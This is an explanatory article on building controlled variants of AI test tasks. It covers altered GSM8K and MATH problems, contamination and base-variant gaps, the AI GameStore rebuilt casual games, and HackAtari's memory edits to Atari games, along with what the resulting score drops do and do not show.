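# Controlled variants of existing test environments for AI models

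## What a test variant is and what it can reveal

People who test AI models often make a new test by altering an old one. GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, includes one that asks for the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. The answer is 3. If the 2 is changed to 86, the answer becomes 129, but the solver still has to halve the amount of blue fibre and add the two amounts. A model's answer to the new problem would show whether it can do this reasoning or had only memorized the answer 3 along with the wording of the original.

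The original robe sum is a *base task*, the existing problem, game or environment that a test maker starts from. The altered sum is a *variant*, a new task made by changing a base task in a known, deliberate way. Test makers create variants mainly because they worry about *contamination*, which occurs when exposure to test material, in training or during the test, raises a model's score without improving the ability being tested. Developers train language models on nearly all the text they can gather, and in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) consider it almost inevitable that published test questions end up in that text.

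The basic measurement is the *base-variant gap*, a model's score on the base tasks minus its score on their variants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 81.6% on GSM8K and 62.1% on the versions with new numbers in *VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a gap of 19.5 points. Qian and colleagues interpret drops like this as a strong sign that many models had trained on GSM8K. They may be right, but a gap alone cannot establish this, because several other factors also lower scores on altered problems.

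### What a change can alter

The robe variant changed a single number. Test makers also change wording, structure, rules and goals. For each kind of change, it matters whether the original solution still works.

| What changes | Example | Does the old solution still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: names, wording, colours, theme | The robe becomes a curtain and the fibre becomes cloth | Yes, and so does a remembered answer |
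| Numerical parameters | 86 bolts of blue fibre instead of 2 | The method usually does; a remembered answer does not |
| Structure: the parts and how they connect | The robe also takes gold fibre, as much as the blue and white together | Only as one step of a longer solution |
| Rules: how the task works | The blue key opens a door that the yellow key used to open | Often not |
| Goal: what counts as success | The question asks how much more blue fibre than white the robe takes | No, though its intermediate steps may still help |

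A change is *solution-preserving* if the method that solved the base task still solves the variant. Surface changes are solution-preserving by definition, and numerical changes mostly are. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deliberately created exceptions. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set drawn from American school competitions, and altered each one twice while keeping the text as close to the original as they could. The original method still solved the "simple" version but not the "hard" one, sometimes only because a key number was now too large for anyone to check every case and the solver needed a general formula.

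Other hard alterations changed the conditions. In one base problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sat in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the variant, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have sat between the first and the third. Only a few words differ, but order now matters, so the answer falls to 1/36.

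Rule changes in games can be sorted more finely, by their effect on the best solution. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simple grid game in which a program may have to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal square. A "barrier" makes the best solution longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A "shortcut" makes it shorter, as when the locked door now stands open. A "delta" changes the steps but not the length, as when the door needs a different key. After a barrier or a delta, a program that repeats its old route can get stuck at the door. After a shortcut, the old route still succeeds but wastes some steps, so a score that counts only successes would stay the same.

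The delta class shows that a new rule does not have to make a task harder. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) used the key swap because it requires the program to take different actions in a sequence of similar length and complexity.

### Incidental and radical features

Altered tests are older than language models. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, trace the computer generation of test questions to the 1970s. Much of that work relies on *templates*, which are tasks with slots for names or numbers and a rule that computes the right answer once the slots are filled. GSM-Symbolic later applied templates to GSM8K. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers for years tested programs on the same games they had trained on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues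 (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 55 environments that allow a stricter test, on variations the program has not trained on. They include alternative modes of Atari games and Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels. Programs normally train on 200 Procgen levels and are then tested on the full range.

Educational testing also distinguishes *radicals*, features that the test maker expects to affect difficulty, from *incidentals*, which the test maker expects not to affect it. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) illustrates the terms with a test in which people memorise a list of numbers. The length of the numbers is a radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The choice and order of the numbers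 are incidentals, provided the test maker leaves out easy ones such as 22.

The expectation can be wrong. In a test where people memorise which emblem sits in which frame, Jahn and colleagues report that incidentals had a small effect that earlier researchers could not ignore. At medium difficulty, two arrangements that should have been equivalent differed by about 12% in predicted score. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, a study of pattern-completion puzzles, found a larger effect. Swapping one type of wrong answer option for another, on otherwise equivalent items, cut accuracy by an estimated 19.9%. The claim that a feature is incidental therefore remains a hypothesis until someone has tried the variants on people or models.

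The distinction also does not match the categories in the table above. Changing a number is incidental if the arithmetic stays easy and radical if it does not. The key swap makes the old solution fail but seems incidental in terms of difficulty.

### Two purposes that pull apart

Some test makers want variants to reduce the benefit of prior exposure. They need tasks that look new but are as hard as the old ones, so they vary incidentals and hold radicals fixed. *Development and Validation of the Computerised Adaptive Beat Alignment Test (CA-BAT)* describes a test of musical timing in which radicals set the difficulty and incidentals add surface variety, which weakens the effect of having seen earlier items.

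Other test makers want a stress test, a change that reveals what success depends on. They have to alter something a model may be relying on, often a rule or a condition, and the new test may well be harder.

In MATH-Perturb, simple and hard variants of the same problems produced very different scores. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple variants and 78.5% of the hard ones. The simple variants gave no sign that stored answers had raised its score on the originals. The hard variants exposed a real weakness, but MATH-Perturb says they are more difficult and require harder skills, so the 16-point fall is a poor measure of contamination.

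Surface changes may also reduce the effects of earlier exposure less than test makers hope. Sommer and Arendasy summarise meta-analyses of people who sat a cognitive test twice. The mean gain was 0.37 to 0.42 (roughly, in standard deviations) on an identical retest and 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternate form. But when the alternate form differed only in surface features, the gain was often nearly as large as on the identical test. A leading explanation is that people refine their strategies for that kind of item, and those strategies still work when the names or shapes change. Models face a similar problem called *soft contamination*, which is exposure to material with the same meaning or structure as a test item but different wording. *LogitTrace* (2025) cites findings that reworded or translated items can still carry contamination effects.

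### Four explanations of a gap

A model may do worse on variants for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply to the same item.

The cause most people have in mind is memory of the base task. The clearest sign is a wrong answer that would have been right for the original. Huang and colleagues found models giving the original's result on a hard variant even though the prompt did not contain the original. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors to memorisation. The sample is small, and their category includes blindly applying a familiar technique as well as recalling a particular problem.

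A variant may also be harder than the original. In one GSM8K problem, a girl receives $5 a day, buys 4 lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the change for 5 days. The version in VarBench has $68 a day, 5 lollipops at 52 cents and 76 days. The steps are the same, but the answer goes from $20 to $4,970.40, and a slip in multiplication becomes much more likely. However, the wrong answer that Qian and colleagues print for this item came from a missed step, not a slip in arithmetic. The model multiplied the $2.60 spent each day by 76 and never subtracted that spending from the allowance.

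Another possibility is that the model can solve the base task without relying on having seen it, but its method is brittle and depends on some feature that the change disturbs. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested this by adding an irrelevant detail to graduate economics problems without changing the verified answer. Accuracy fell, and the models rated the altered problems as easier. The problems were private, so recall of published originals is unlikely to explain the drop. Brittleness matters more on some tests than on others. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation in scores due to item difficulty from variation due to altered prompts, and finds that difficulty accounts for most of the variation on several well-known tests, including the science questions of ARC.

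Finally, the variant may be faulty. When Qian and colleagues had a language model turn the robe sum into a template, it proposed any whole number from 1 to 100 for the blue fibre. Odd numbers give a fractional number of white bolts, but the problem counts whole bolts, so a human checker restricted the range to even numbers. Across the whole set, checkers changed around 60% of the value ranges and corrected 15% of the functions that compute the answers. They also found seven original GSM8K problems with wrong official answers. Without these checks, some of the lost points would have come from errors in the test.

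### Subtracting the difficulty of the variant

A *reference group* helps to separate these causes. It consists of people or models whose exposure to the base task is known, and its scores show whether the variants are harder in themselves. Suppose a model falls from 90% on the base tasks to 80% on the variants, while a reference group that never saw the originals falls from 90% to 82%. The *excess gap* is the model's gap minus the group's gap:

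Excess gap = (90 − 80) − (90 − 82) = 10 − 8 = 2 points

A reference group that had nothing to remember also lost eight of the ten points, so most of the drop is not evidence of memorisation. The remaining two points might come from memory, from a brittle method that the reference group does not share, or from chance. Whether chance can be ruled out depends on the statistical design, above all on the number of items.

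*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) generalizes this correction. It gives both tests to a set of reference models and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the original test from its score on the comparison test. It defines contamination as performance on the original above that prediction. In its illustrative example, a model scores 72% on the original and 60% on the comparison test, a plain gap of 12 points. The curve predicts only 37% on the original for a model at that level, so the comparison test was easier and the estimated inflation is 35 points. A plain gap can therefore understate contamination as well as exaggerate it. Even a gap of zero proves little because, as Kirk and colleagues note, a program performing at chance on both tests also has no gap.

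Finding the reference group is the hard part in practice. Training data are mostly secret, and sorting models by age does not solve the problem, because newer models are both more capable and more exposed to the test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) therefore compares each model with itself, on the original wording of an item and on a paraphrase. This avoids comparing unlike groups of models, but it works only if the paraphrase is equally hard and having seen the original does not help the model answer it.

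### Difficulty and demand level

Scores from a reference group can show that a variant is harder, but not why. *Difficulty* is how often a stated group of people or models fails a task. *Demand level* is how much of one named ability, such as memory or planning, the task requires, on a fixed scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an exercise made of ten simple additions, which is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes the exercise only about 60% of the time. Its failure rate rises from 5% to about 40%, although no single step requires more quantitative reasoning than before. Removing options from a multiple-choice question lowers its difficulty by making a lucky guess more likely,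 without changing the reasoning it requires.

Zhou and colleagues rate how much a task demands of each ability, from 0 to "5 or above", using a written rubric for each. They separately rate how unusual the task is, because a model may succeed on a common task through familiarity. The ratings describe the task and do not depend on who attempts it.

A game designer can target one demand on the player by choosing which mechanic to change. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a mouse collects cheese while a cat moves along one of the platforms. A human player proposed a variant in which the cat chases the mouse through the whole space but has a limited field of view. Ying and colleagues judge that this variant takes more planning and more reasoning about what the cat knows. Making the original cat faster might cause just as many defeats, but those would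 indicate poor timing.

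## Casual video games rebuilt and altered: AI GameStore

The cat-and-mouse game comes from AI GameStore, a collection of 100 short video games that Ying and colleagues made to compare AI models with ordinary people. They ultimately want to sample from all the games that people could design and other people could enjoy. They argue that people invent games partly as practice for real activities, so a machine that could learn any such game would need much the same abilities as a person. One hundred casual games are a small sample for so broad an aim, and they call the collection a first step.

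AI GameStore alters games in two ways. Ying and colleagues rebuild commercial games in new code, and they let people invent new mechanics for the rebuilt games. Their model scores come only from the rebuilt games.

### From app chart to test game

AI GameStore avoids several problems with testing models on commercial games by using new versions, written mostly by language models. Licences restrict the use of the original games, which run on many different engines, and some need faster reactions than a model can manage when each reply takes several seconds. Developers could also train their models on games that anyone can buy.

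Ying and colleagues started with the top 100 games in five categories of the Apple App Store in each of 15 countries, a total of 7,500 chart places, and added the top 500 independent games on Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then scored the remaining games for suitability. A suitable game could be played within a few minutes, produced a numerical score, needed little specialist knowledge (which ruled out poker), and could run in p5.js, a JavaScript library for drawing and animation. They selected 100 games.

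Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the first version of each game from a description of the original. It followed a specification that was designed largely around what models can and cannot do. Every game can pause, so a slow model has time to choose its next move. Players use only the keyboard, because it is hard to get models to steer a cursor. The score rises as the player makes progress, the levels get harder, and players have enough lives for a beginner to fail a few times and continue.

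A language model then writes a test script that simulates key presses and looks for bugs, and the code is repaired until it passes. The script can find a frozen screen or a key that does nothing, but it is much less useful for judging whether a level is good, and the levels that models wrote were often trivial or impossible. So a person plays the game and describes its problems in plain English, which the model turns into new code. The 100 games needed an average of 4.7 rounds of correction and about 30 minutes of human work each. Ying and colleagues did all the correcting themselves.

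Three of them then rated each game from 0 to 5 on seven abilities: visual processing, spatial-temporal coordination (well-timed, precise movement), memory, planning, physical reasoning, social reasoning and world-model learning (working out, through play, rules that the game's description leaves out). A 0 means the game does not need the ability, and a 5 means it needs an extremely sophisticated form of it.

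### Rebuilding a game and inventing a mechanic

A rebuilt game is already a variant of the commercial one. Its code, artwork and levels are new, and a keyboard replaces any touchscreen controls, but the central mechanic should stay the same. To check this, Ying and colleagues asked 25 people to play a rebuilt game for two minutes. Each person then watched a 30-second clip of the source game and a clip of another game chosen at random, and rated how similar each was to the game they had played. On a scale from 0 to 100, the source games averaged 85.6 for similarity of mechanics, and the randomly chosen games averaged 16.8. For similarity of the abilities required, the averages were 80.6 and 29.9.

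People can evidently tell which game a rebuilt version came from. But a random game is a weak comparison, and a copy of Angry Birds with much harder levels would probably pass the same check. The ratings are therefore evidence that rebuilding keeps the kind of task, but they are little evidence that it keeps the difficulty. The models did not play the commercial originals, so there is no base-variant gap for this step either.

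Ying and colleagues call the finished copy of a game the base game. Players can then request new rules for it through the same interface they use to request repairs. Ying and colleagues hope to make many test games from a few source games this way, and to have new ones for models that have learned the existing games. PlayTrain similarly alters the mechanics of Atari games.

### What the new cat demands

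In the base version of the cat-and-mouse game, the player can treat the cat as a moving obstacle and fetch the cheese when the cat is at the far end of its platform. In the variant, the cat chases the mouse but notices only what is in its line of sight, so it helps to consider what the cat can see, where it will go next and whether a platform would hide the mouse. Ying and colleagues give a similar example of social reasoning, a shooting game in which the player has to think about an enemy's line of sight and path.

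The table below applies their 0–5 scales to both versions. The ratings are an illustration and do not come from the AI GameStore raters.

| Ability | Base game | Variant | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 0 | 3 | The player has to track what the cat knows and wants |
| Planning | 1 | 3 | A route to the cheese also needs a way out |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 2 | 3 | The cat can now catch the mouse anywhere |
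| World-model learning | 0 | 0 or 2 | It depends on whether the description mentions the cat's limited sight |

The variant demands more social reasoning, but it also raises the demand for planning almost as much and for timing a little. A model that did worse on the variant might have misjudged what the cat could see, or it might have judged that correctly and jumped too late.

A cleaner comparison would have the cat chase the mouse in both versions and change only the cat's eyesight. The player would need quick movement and a good route in both, but could also gain by hiding from a cat with limited sight. The difference between the two scores would then be a better measure of social reasoning. However, a cat that can lose sight of the mouse is easier to escape, so the version that calls for more social reasoning might well be the easier one. And if the cat is slow, a player can ignore its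 eyesight and outrun it, so social reasoning would help but wouldn't be necessary. The designer could speed the cat up until running alone fails, but that would bring back the time pressure. It might be better to let the cat and the mouse take turns.

The way the game presents the new rule also affects which abilities it tests. If the description doesn't mention the cat's eyesight, the player has to discover it and so has to do more world-model learning. If the game draws the cat's field of view on the screen, the player doesn't have to discover it, but much of the social reasoning is reduced to avoiding a shaded area.

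Abilities are easier to separate in written questions than in action games, which tend to bundle them because the player has to see, decide and move at the same time. Zhou and colleagues use the example of the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, one has to keep track of her false belief. They suggest rating the task about 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Across the 16,108 test items they rated, the demands correlated only moderately, so some items are high on one ability and low on another.

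Two students used the AI GameStore interface to propose variants of 30 games. Ying and colleagues did not use these variants in their model evaluation. They have shown that a person can describe a new mechanic and get a playable game back. They also propose that the new mechanic raises a chosen demand by a known amount without raising the others, but they have not measured this.

### Predicting success from demands

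One might measure it with a method like Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe (annotated demand levels). A language model uses their rubrics to rate each test item's demands on 18 scales, which cover abilities, areas of knowledge, and the item's length and unusualness. They ran 15 models on the items, plotted how each model's success changed as each demand rose, and used the curves to give each model an ability level on every scale.

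Comparing the two sets of numbers helps predict whether a model will succeed on an item. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. If a variant lowered that demand from 4 to 2 and changed nothing else, the model should have a much better chance. Zhou and colleagues found that demand levels predicted success better than methods based on a numerical summary of the text or on a fine-tuned language model, particularly for new tasks and new benchmarks.

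A well-made pair of cat-and-mouse games would directly test such a prediction. Models with strong planning and weak social reasoning should lose more points than models with the opposite profile when the cat's eyesight starts to matter. But ADeLe deals with single questions, and a game is a long series of decisions in which an early mistake affects what follows. Ying and colleagues say the method would need adapting. They also found that 100 games were too few to build a reliable statistical model linking scores to the full set of demands.

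### How people and models scored

To set a human baseline, Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds each, without returning to any of them. On average, between ten and eleven people played each game, a rather small group for setting a standard, especially in games where scores vary widely.

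Seven models played every game three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-32B. They played through a *harness*, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its actions and records the score. The harness paused the game after every second of play and sent the model a description of the game, the latest screenshots, its previous actions and a scratchpad of its own notes. The model replied with actions for the next second, divided into five steps of 0.2 seconds. Each game ended after 120 exchanges. People finished in two minutes, while the models typically took 12 to 18 times as long.

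Raw scores mean different things in different games, so Ying and colleagues converted them:

Normalised score = 100 × (model's raw score ÷ median human score)

They counted scores below 1 as 1 and scores above 10,000 as 10,000, then took the geometric mean over the 100 games. (For two games, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the scores.) The median human player scores 100 by definition. GPT-5.2 had the highest score among the models, 8.26, though one caption gives 8.5. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

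The overall score of about 8% of the human level averages uneven results. In roughly two-thirds of the games the models made some progress, usually reaching 10% to 30% of the human median, and they beat it in a handful. In the other 30% to 40% they made almost no progress. The overall score depends partly on how such failures are counted. A model that scored 20% of the human median in two-thirds of the games and zero in the rest would have a geometric mean of about 7.4% if the zeros were counted as 1%, but about 3.4% if they were counted as 0.1%. Because the choice of minimum is arbitrary, the share of games in which the models made almost no progress is more informative than the overall score.

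Slow reactions do not seem to explain the gap. The harness paused the games while the models generated their responses, and the models scored about the same in games that needed little precise timing as they did overall.

### Scores by demand

Ying and colleagues found that the models did worst on games that require memory, planning or world-model learning, and that scores fell as games required more abilities at once. The next table groups the games by their highest-rated ability and shows scores averaged over the models.

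| Highest-rated ability | Model score (human median = 100) | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 15.5 | 17 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 8.3 | 38 |
| Physical reasoning | 6.9 | 6 |
| No single highest ability | 4.7 | 29 |
| World-model learning | 4.2 | 3 |
| Planning | 3.6 | 4 |
| Social reasoning | 3.4 | 1 |
| Memory | – | 0 |

The breakdown covers 98 games, and its lowest scores rest on very little evidence. Only one game represents social reasoning, and most characters in the collection are too simple to respond to what the player may be thinking. Memory is never the highest-rated demand, so the evidence about it comes from games that also require other abilities. Ying and colleagues call these group means descriptive, which seems right, because a planning game and a matching game differ in their rules, scoring, length and artwork as well as in how much planning they need.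 A controlled variant would keep most of the other features the same, so it is a pity that the evaluation did not include the 30 proposed variants.

The memory result is also hard to interpret. A game counts as demanding memory if the player has to use information from earlier frames, but the harness showed the models only the frames since their last decision. People could remember what they had seen before that, while the models had only what they had written in the scratchpad. A low score might therefore reflect poor note-taking, or a harness that discarded frames the model could have used.

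The ratings are fairly consistent. The three raters reached an overall Krippendorff's alpha of .81 before discussing their disagreements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha for individual abilities ranged from .56 to .84. For abilities at the lower end, a one-level difference between two games may only reflect disagreement between raters, which would matter a good deal for a variant designed to raise a demand by one level. All three raters also belonged to the team that made the games, so outsiders using the same rubrics might agree less.

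Ying and colleagues also compared their results with established tests. For example, the models' ranking on planning games had a correlation of .82 with their ranking on Blocksworld, a test of planning with stacks of blocks. The correlations were .70 for memory and .66 for world-model learning, each against a different outside test. These results are some reassurance that the games measure something real, but weaker evidence that they measure the seven abilities separately. With only seven models, some of them much stronger than others overall, almost any two sensible tests would rank them similarly.

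### Newer models and better harnesses

These results are for models from 2025, and scores have since risen a great deal. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, a harness that stores every past frame. The model can retrieve any frame, enlarge part of it or read exact colours, and it keeps notes about the game. In three runs on the ten public AI GameStore games, it scored 119.99, 148.58 and 140.06, compared with a human median of 100. GPT-5.2 had scored 6.71 on the same games with the original harness.

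A model can score above 100 without beating the median player in most of the games. For example, a model that scored 85 in nine games and the maximum of 10,000 in the tenth would have a geometric mean of 137. But a model that failed completely in several games could not easily score above 100, so the February 2026 pattern, in which models made no progress in a third of the games, does not hold for this model and harness on the public games.

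Ying and colleagues had run a small check of their own on how much of the improvement was due to the harness. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scored 12.46 on the ten public games, against 5.91 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. Because the model changed along with the harness, the check cannot separate their effects. With only ten games, the 95% confidence interval around the 5.91 was also wide, from 2.06 to 16.90, and included the new score, though a game-by-game comparison would be more sensitive.

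Han and colleagues make a better comparison by using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both their harness and the official one. Theirs clearly did better on AI GameStore. They also tested the parts of their harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that do not tell the player the rules or the goal. Its score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people playing for the first time. With a basic harness that showed it images, the model scored 47.32. Higher limits on time and actions, a continuous conversation and written notes raised the score to 70.05. Adding access to past frames, which the model could enlarge, raised it to 94.10, and adding exact colour values raised it to 99.00.

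OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect from a smaller change. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material instead of losing it. Likewise, a low score on a memory-heavy game in AI GameStore can result from the harness as much as from the model. A comparison between a base game and a variant would have to use the same harness for both, and even that may not be enough if the variant depends more on something the harness does badly.

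Han and colleagues also altered a set of games and reported scores for both versions, which the AI GameStore evaluation does not do. They redrew the ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions and kept the rules the same. The score fell from 99.00 to 84.12, and the number of actions rose from 9,126 to 20,640. Since the rules did not change, the score most likely fell because the images were harder to read. A change that looks cosmetic can therefore make a test more visually demanding and lower the score by about 15 points, even if the model has not memorised any answers.

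### How new are the rebuilt games?

Ying and colleagues try to prevent contamination in two main ways. They use new code and levels, so knowing the commercial title does not reveal the exact layouts, controls or behaviour of the test version. They also released only ten of the games and kept the other 90 as a private test set, with access on request. They see new mechanics as a further protection, but concede that no benchmark can rule out all transfer from related games or from general data about how people play.

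The concession matters because the selection process favours famous games. A game with 10,000 reviews probably has walkthroughs, videos and forum posts online. In the rebuilt version of Water Sort, where the player pours coloured liquids between tubes until each holds one colour, the levels are new but advice about keeping a tube empty still works. This would be soft contamination, and the old advice becomes more useful as the copy gets closer to the original. Comparing the models with people does not remove the problem, since many of the 106 players may have known the originals too. Testing whether a model recognises the source game could help.

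Contamination normally raises scores, so it cannot explain why the first seven models did so badly. It is a more serious worry for the later result from GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the ten public games. Han and colleagues say they cannot rule out that its training data included those games. They did not test the model on the 90 private games, where a score well above 100 would be much stronger evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar casual game.

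### Games whose rules the player must discover

In an earlier proposal, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard for novelty. They define a novel game as one whose rules, mechanics, object properties or goals are hidden at first or change during play. Unseen levels and altered numbers do not qualify, because a player can succeed at them using prior understanding. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier tests changed or hid the rules, but object that the games were often very simple and that researchers mostly recorded final performance. They are more interested in how, and how quickly, a player comes to understand the game.

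Their account of that process uses Bayes' rule, which says how beliefs should change with evidence:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × … × P(Ωₙ | Ωₙ₊₁)

Here e is what the player has observed, Ω₁ is a belief about this particular game, Ω₂ and the terms above it are increasingly general beliefs about games and the world, and Ω stands for all of these beliefs together. Suppose the cat runs straight past a mouse hiding behind a platform. The belief that the cat cannot see through platforms makes this observation likely (the first factor), and it was already plausible to anyone who had met guards with limited sight in other games (the second factor). A player with good general beliefs needs only one or two such observations, while a player without them may need dozens.

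On this view, transfer from related games is part of the ability being tested, and people rely on it all the time. It becomes contamination when a model carries over the solution to the specific game, such as a memorised route, rather than a general idea of how games tend to work. The line between the two is not sharp. Knowing that chasers in games often have blind spots seems fair, but knowing the best opening in Water Sort is harder to classify.

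By the 2025 standard, most of AI GameStore is not very novel, because the player gets a description and the controls, and world-model learning is the highest-rated demand in only three games. The cat-and-mouse variant would count as novel if its description left out the cat's limited sight. AI GameStore partly records the process of learning, since Ying and colleagues plotted the scores second by second on the ten public games. People improved steadily, while the models often gained some points early and then stalled. In the Water Sort game, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped.

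A test can also surprise players with new rules without hiding them. The Scientific American opinion article *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a test in which an AI is told the rules of a game in plain English only when play begins, and then has to follow them exactly. This would measure how well a model applies an unfamiliar rule, whereas a hidden rule also tests whether the model can find it. A cat-and-mouse variant could explain the cat's eyesight to some players and leave others to discover it. Comparing the two groups' scores would show fairly directly how much harder the game is when players must discover the rule.

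ARC-AGI-3, with its unstated rules and goals, is much closer to the 2025 proposal than AI GameStore is, and models have improved on it quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 with the standard harness. For newer models in the same harness, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists top scores of 70.31 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.17 for an earlier checkpoint of Claude Fable 5.2. AI GameStore found that its seven models had difficulty with hidden rules, but their successors may already have much less.

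## Atari games with altered mechanics

It is uncertain how much GPT-5.6 Sol had seen of the AI GameStore games before its test, but researchers have a full record of what the programs they train to play Atari games have seen. These programs are *reinforcement learning agents*, which start by acting more or less at random and gradually adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, such as points in a game. Researchers usually train each agent on a single game, often for millions of frames, and on nothing else.

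Atari is an unusually clean case because the agent has practised the base game by design, so researchers don't need to check for hidden exposure. If its score falls on a variant, the open question is whether practice taught it something too narrow or the variant is harder.

Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of emulated games for the Atari 2600 console. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) call it by far the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning, but object that it does not let researchers vary the games. Their tool of the same name began with 50 variations on 16 games.

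### Overwriting the console's memory

The games' source code is not openly available, so HackAtari changes a game by writing to the console's working memory while the game runs. This memory has only 128 one-byte cells, and earlier researchers had worked out which ones hold the position, colour or speed of many objects on the screen. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Setting cells 33 to 43 to the same number gives the cars the same speed, so they drive in columns.

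Pong takes more work. The agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. Cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect, because the game ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step. A number written into cell 21 does move the paddle. In the variant called LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it back. At each step of the game, HackAtari does the following:

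1. It reads the positions of the ball and the opponent, and keeps those from the step before.
2. It compares the two ball positions to see which way the ball is travelling.
3. If the ball is heading for the agent, it writes into cell 21 the position the opponent had when it hit the ball. This holds the paddle still.
4. If the ball is heading for the opponent, it leaves the cell alone and the opponent plays normally.

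The ball, the agent's paddle and the scoring are unchanged. The opponent freezes only while it has no ball to return. If anything, this should make it easier to beat, since it starts moving late for its next shot.

### What the Pong agent had learned to follow

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Pong with PPO, a widely used training method, and then tested them on the LazyEnemy variant without further training. The score in Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 points wins. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 in ordinary Pong to −12.6 in LazyEnemy, which is roughly a change from a 21–5 win to an 8–21 loss.

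The likely reason is that the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can win many points by moving its own paddle to the same height as the opponent's. In LazyEnemy, the opponent's paddle stops being a good guide when the agent has to return the ball, and the agent misses even though the ball is visible. The agent receives the last four frames at every step, so a lack of information about the ball's path does not explain the misses.

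Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers support this diagnosis. When they hid the opponent, the agents also failed to catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect an agent's decision, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that understood the game. Such a map can show that the opponent's paddle matters to the agent, but not that the agent is using it as a substitute for the ball.

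Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents on LazyEnemy from the start. These agents scored 18.1 on it, slightly better than the first agents had scored on ordinary Pong, which suggests that the frozen opponent does not make the game harder to play.

### Four other changes

The remaining variants differ a good deal in what they ask of the player.

- In Freeway with stopped cars, the cars are still visible but do not move, and the chicken can walk straight across.
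- In Space Invaders with shifted shields, the barriers that protect the player from enemy fire stand in a different place. The aliens and the scoring do not change.
- In Kangaroo without danger, the player still climbs to the top of the screen to rescue a young kangaroo, but the monkeys and the deadly falling coconuts are gone.
- In one-armed Boxing, the player can punch only with the right arm.

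Stopping the cars and removing the coconuts both take away obstacles. Shifting the shields neither adds nor removes an obstacle, though an agent that has memorised where to stand may do worse. Losing an arm is a handicap, and people played worse without it.

### The argument from simplification

Researchers who test robustness usually make a task harder, which tends to lower people's scores too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on changes that make the task easier, such as removing an obstacle. If an agent that plays the original game well scores lower on an easier variant, while people who have practised the original do at least as well, added difficulty is a poor explanation for the agent's lower score. More likely, the agent had learned something that worked only in the original.

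The same reasoning fits the formula for the excess gap, the agent's gap minus the reference group's. When people improve on the variant, their gap is negative, and subtracting it makes the agent's excess gap larger than its plain gap. With the 2024 scores for Pong, where people went from −13.7 to −12.2, the sum is:

Excess gap = (16.0 − (−12.6)) − (−13.7 − (−12.2)) = 28.6 + 1.5 = 30.1 points

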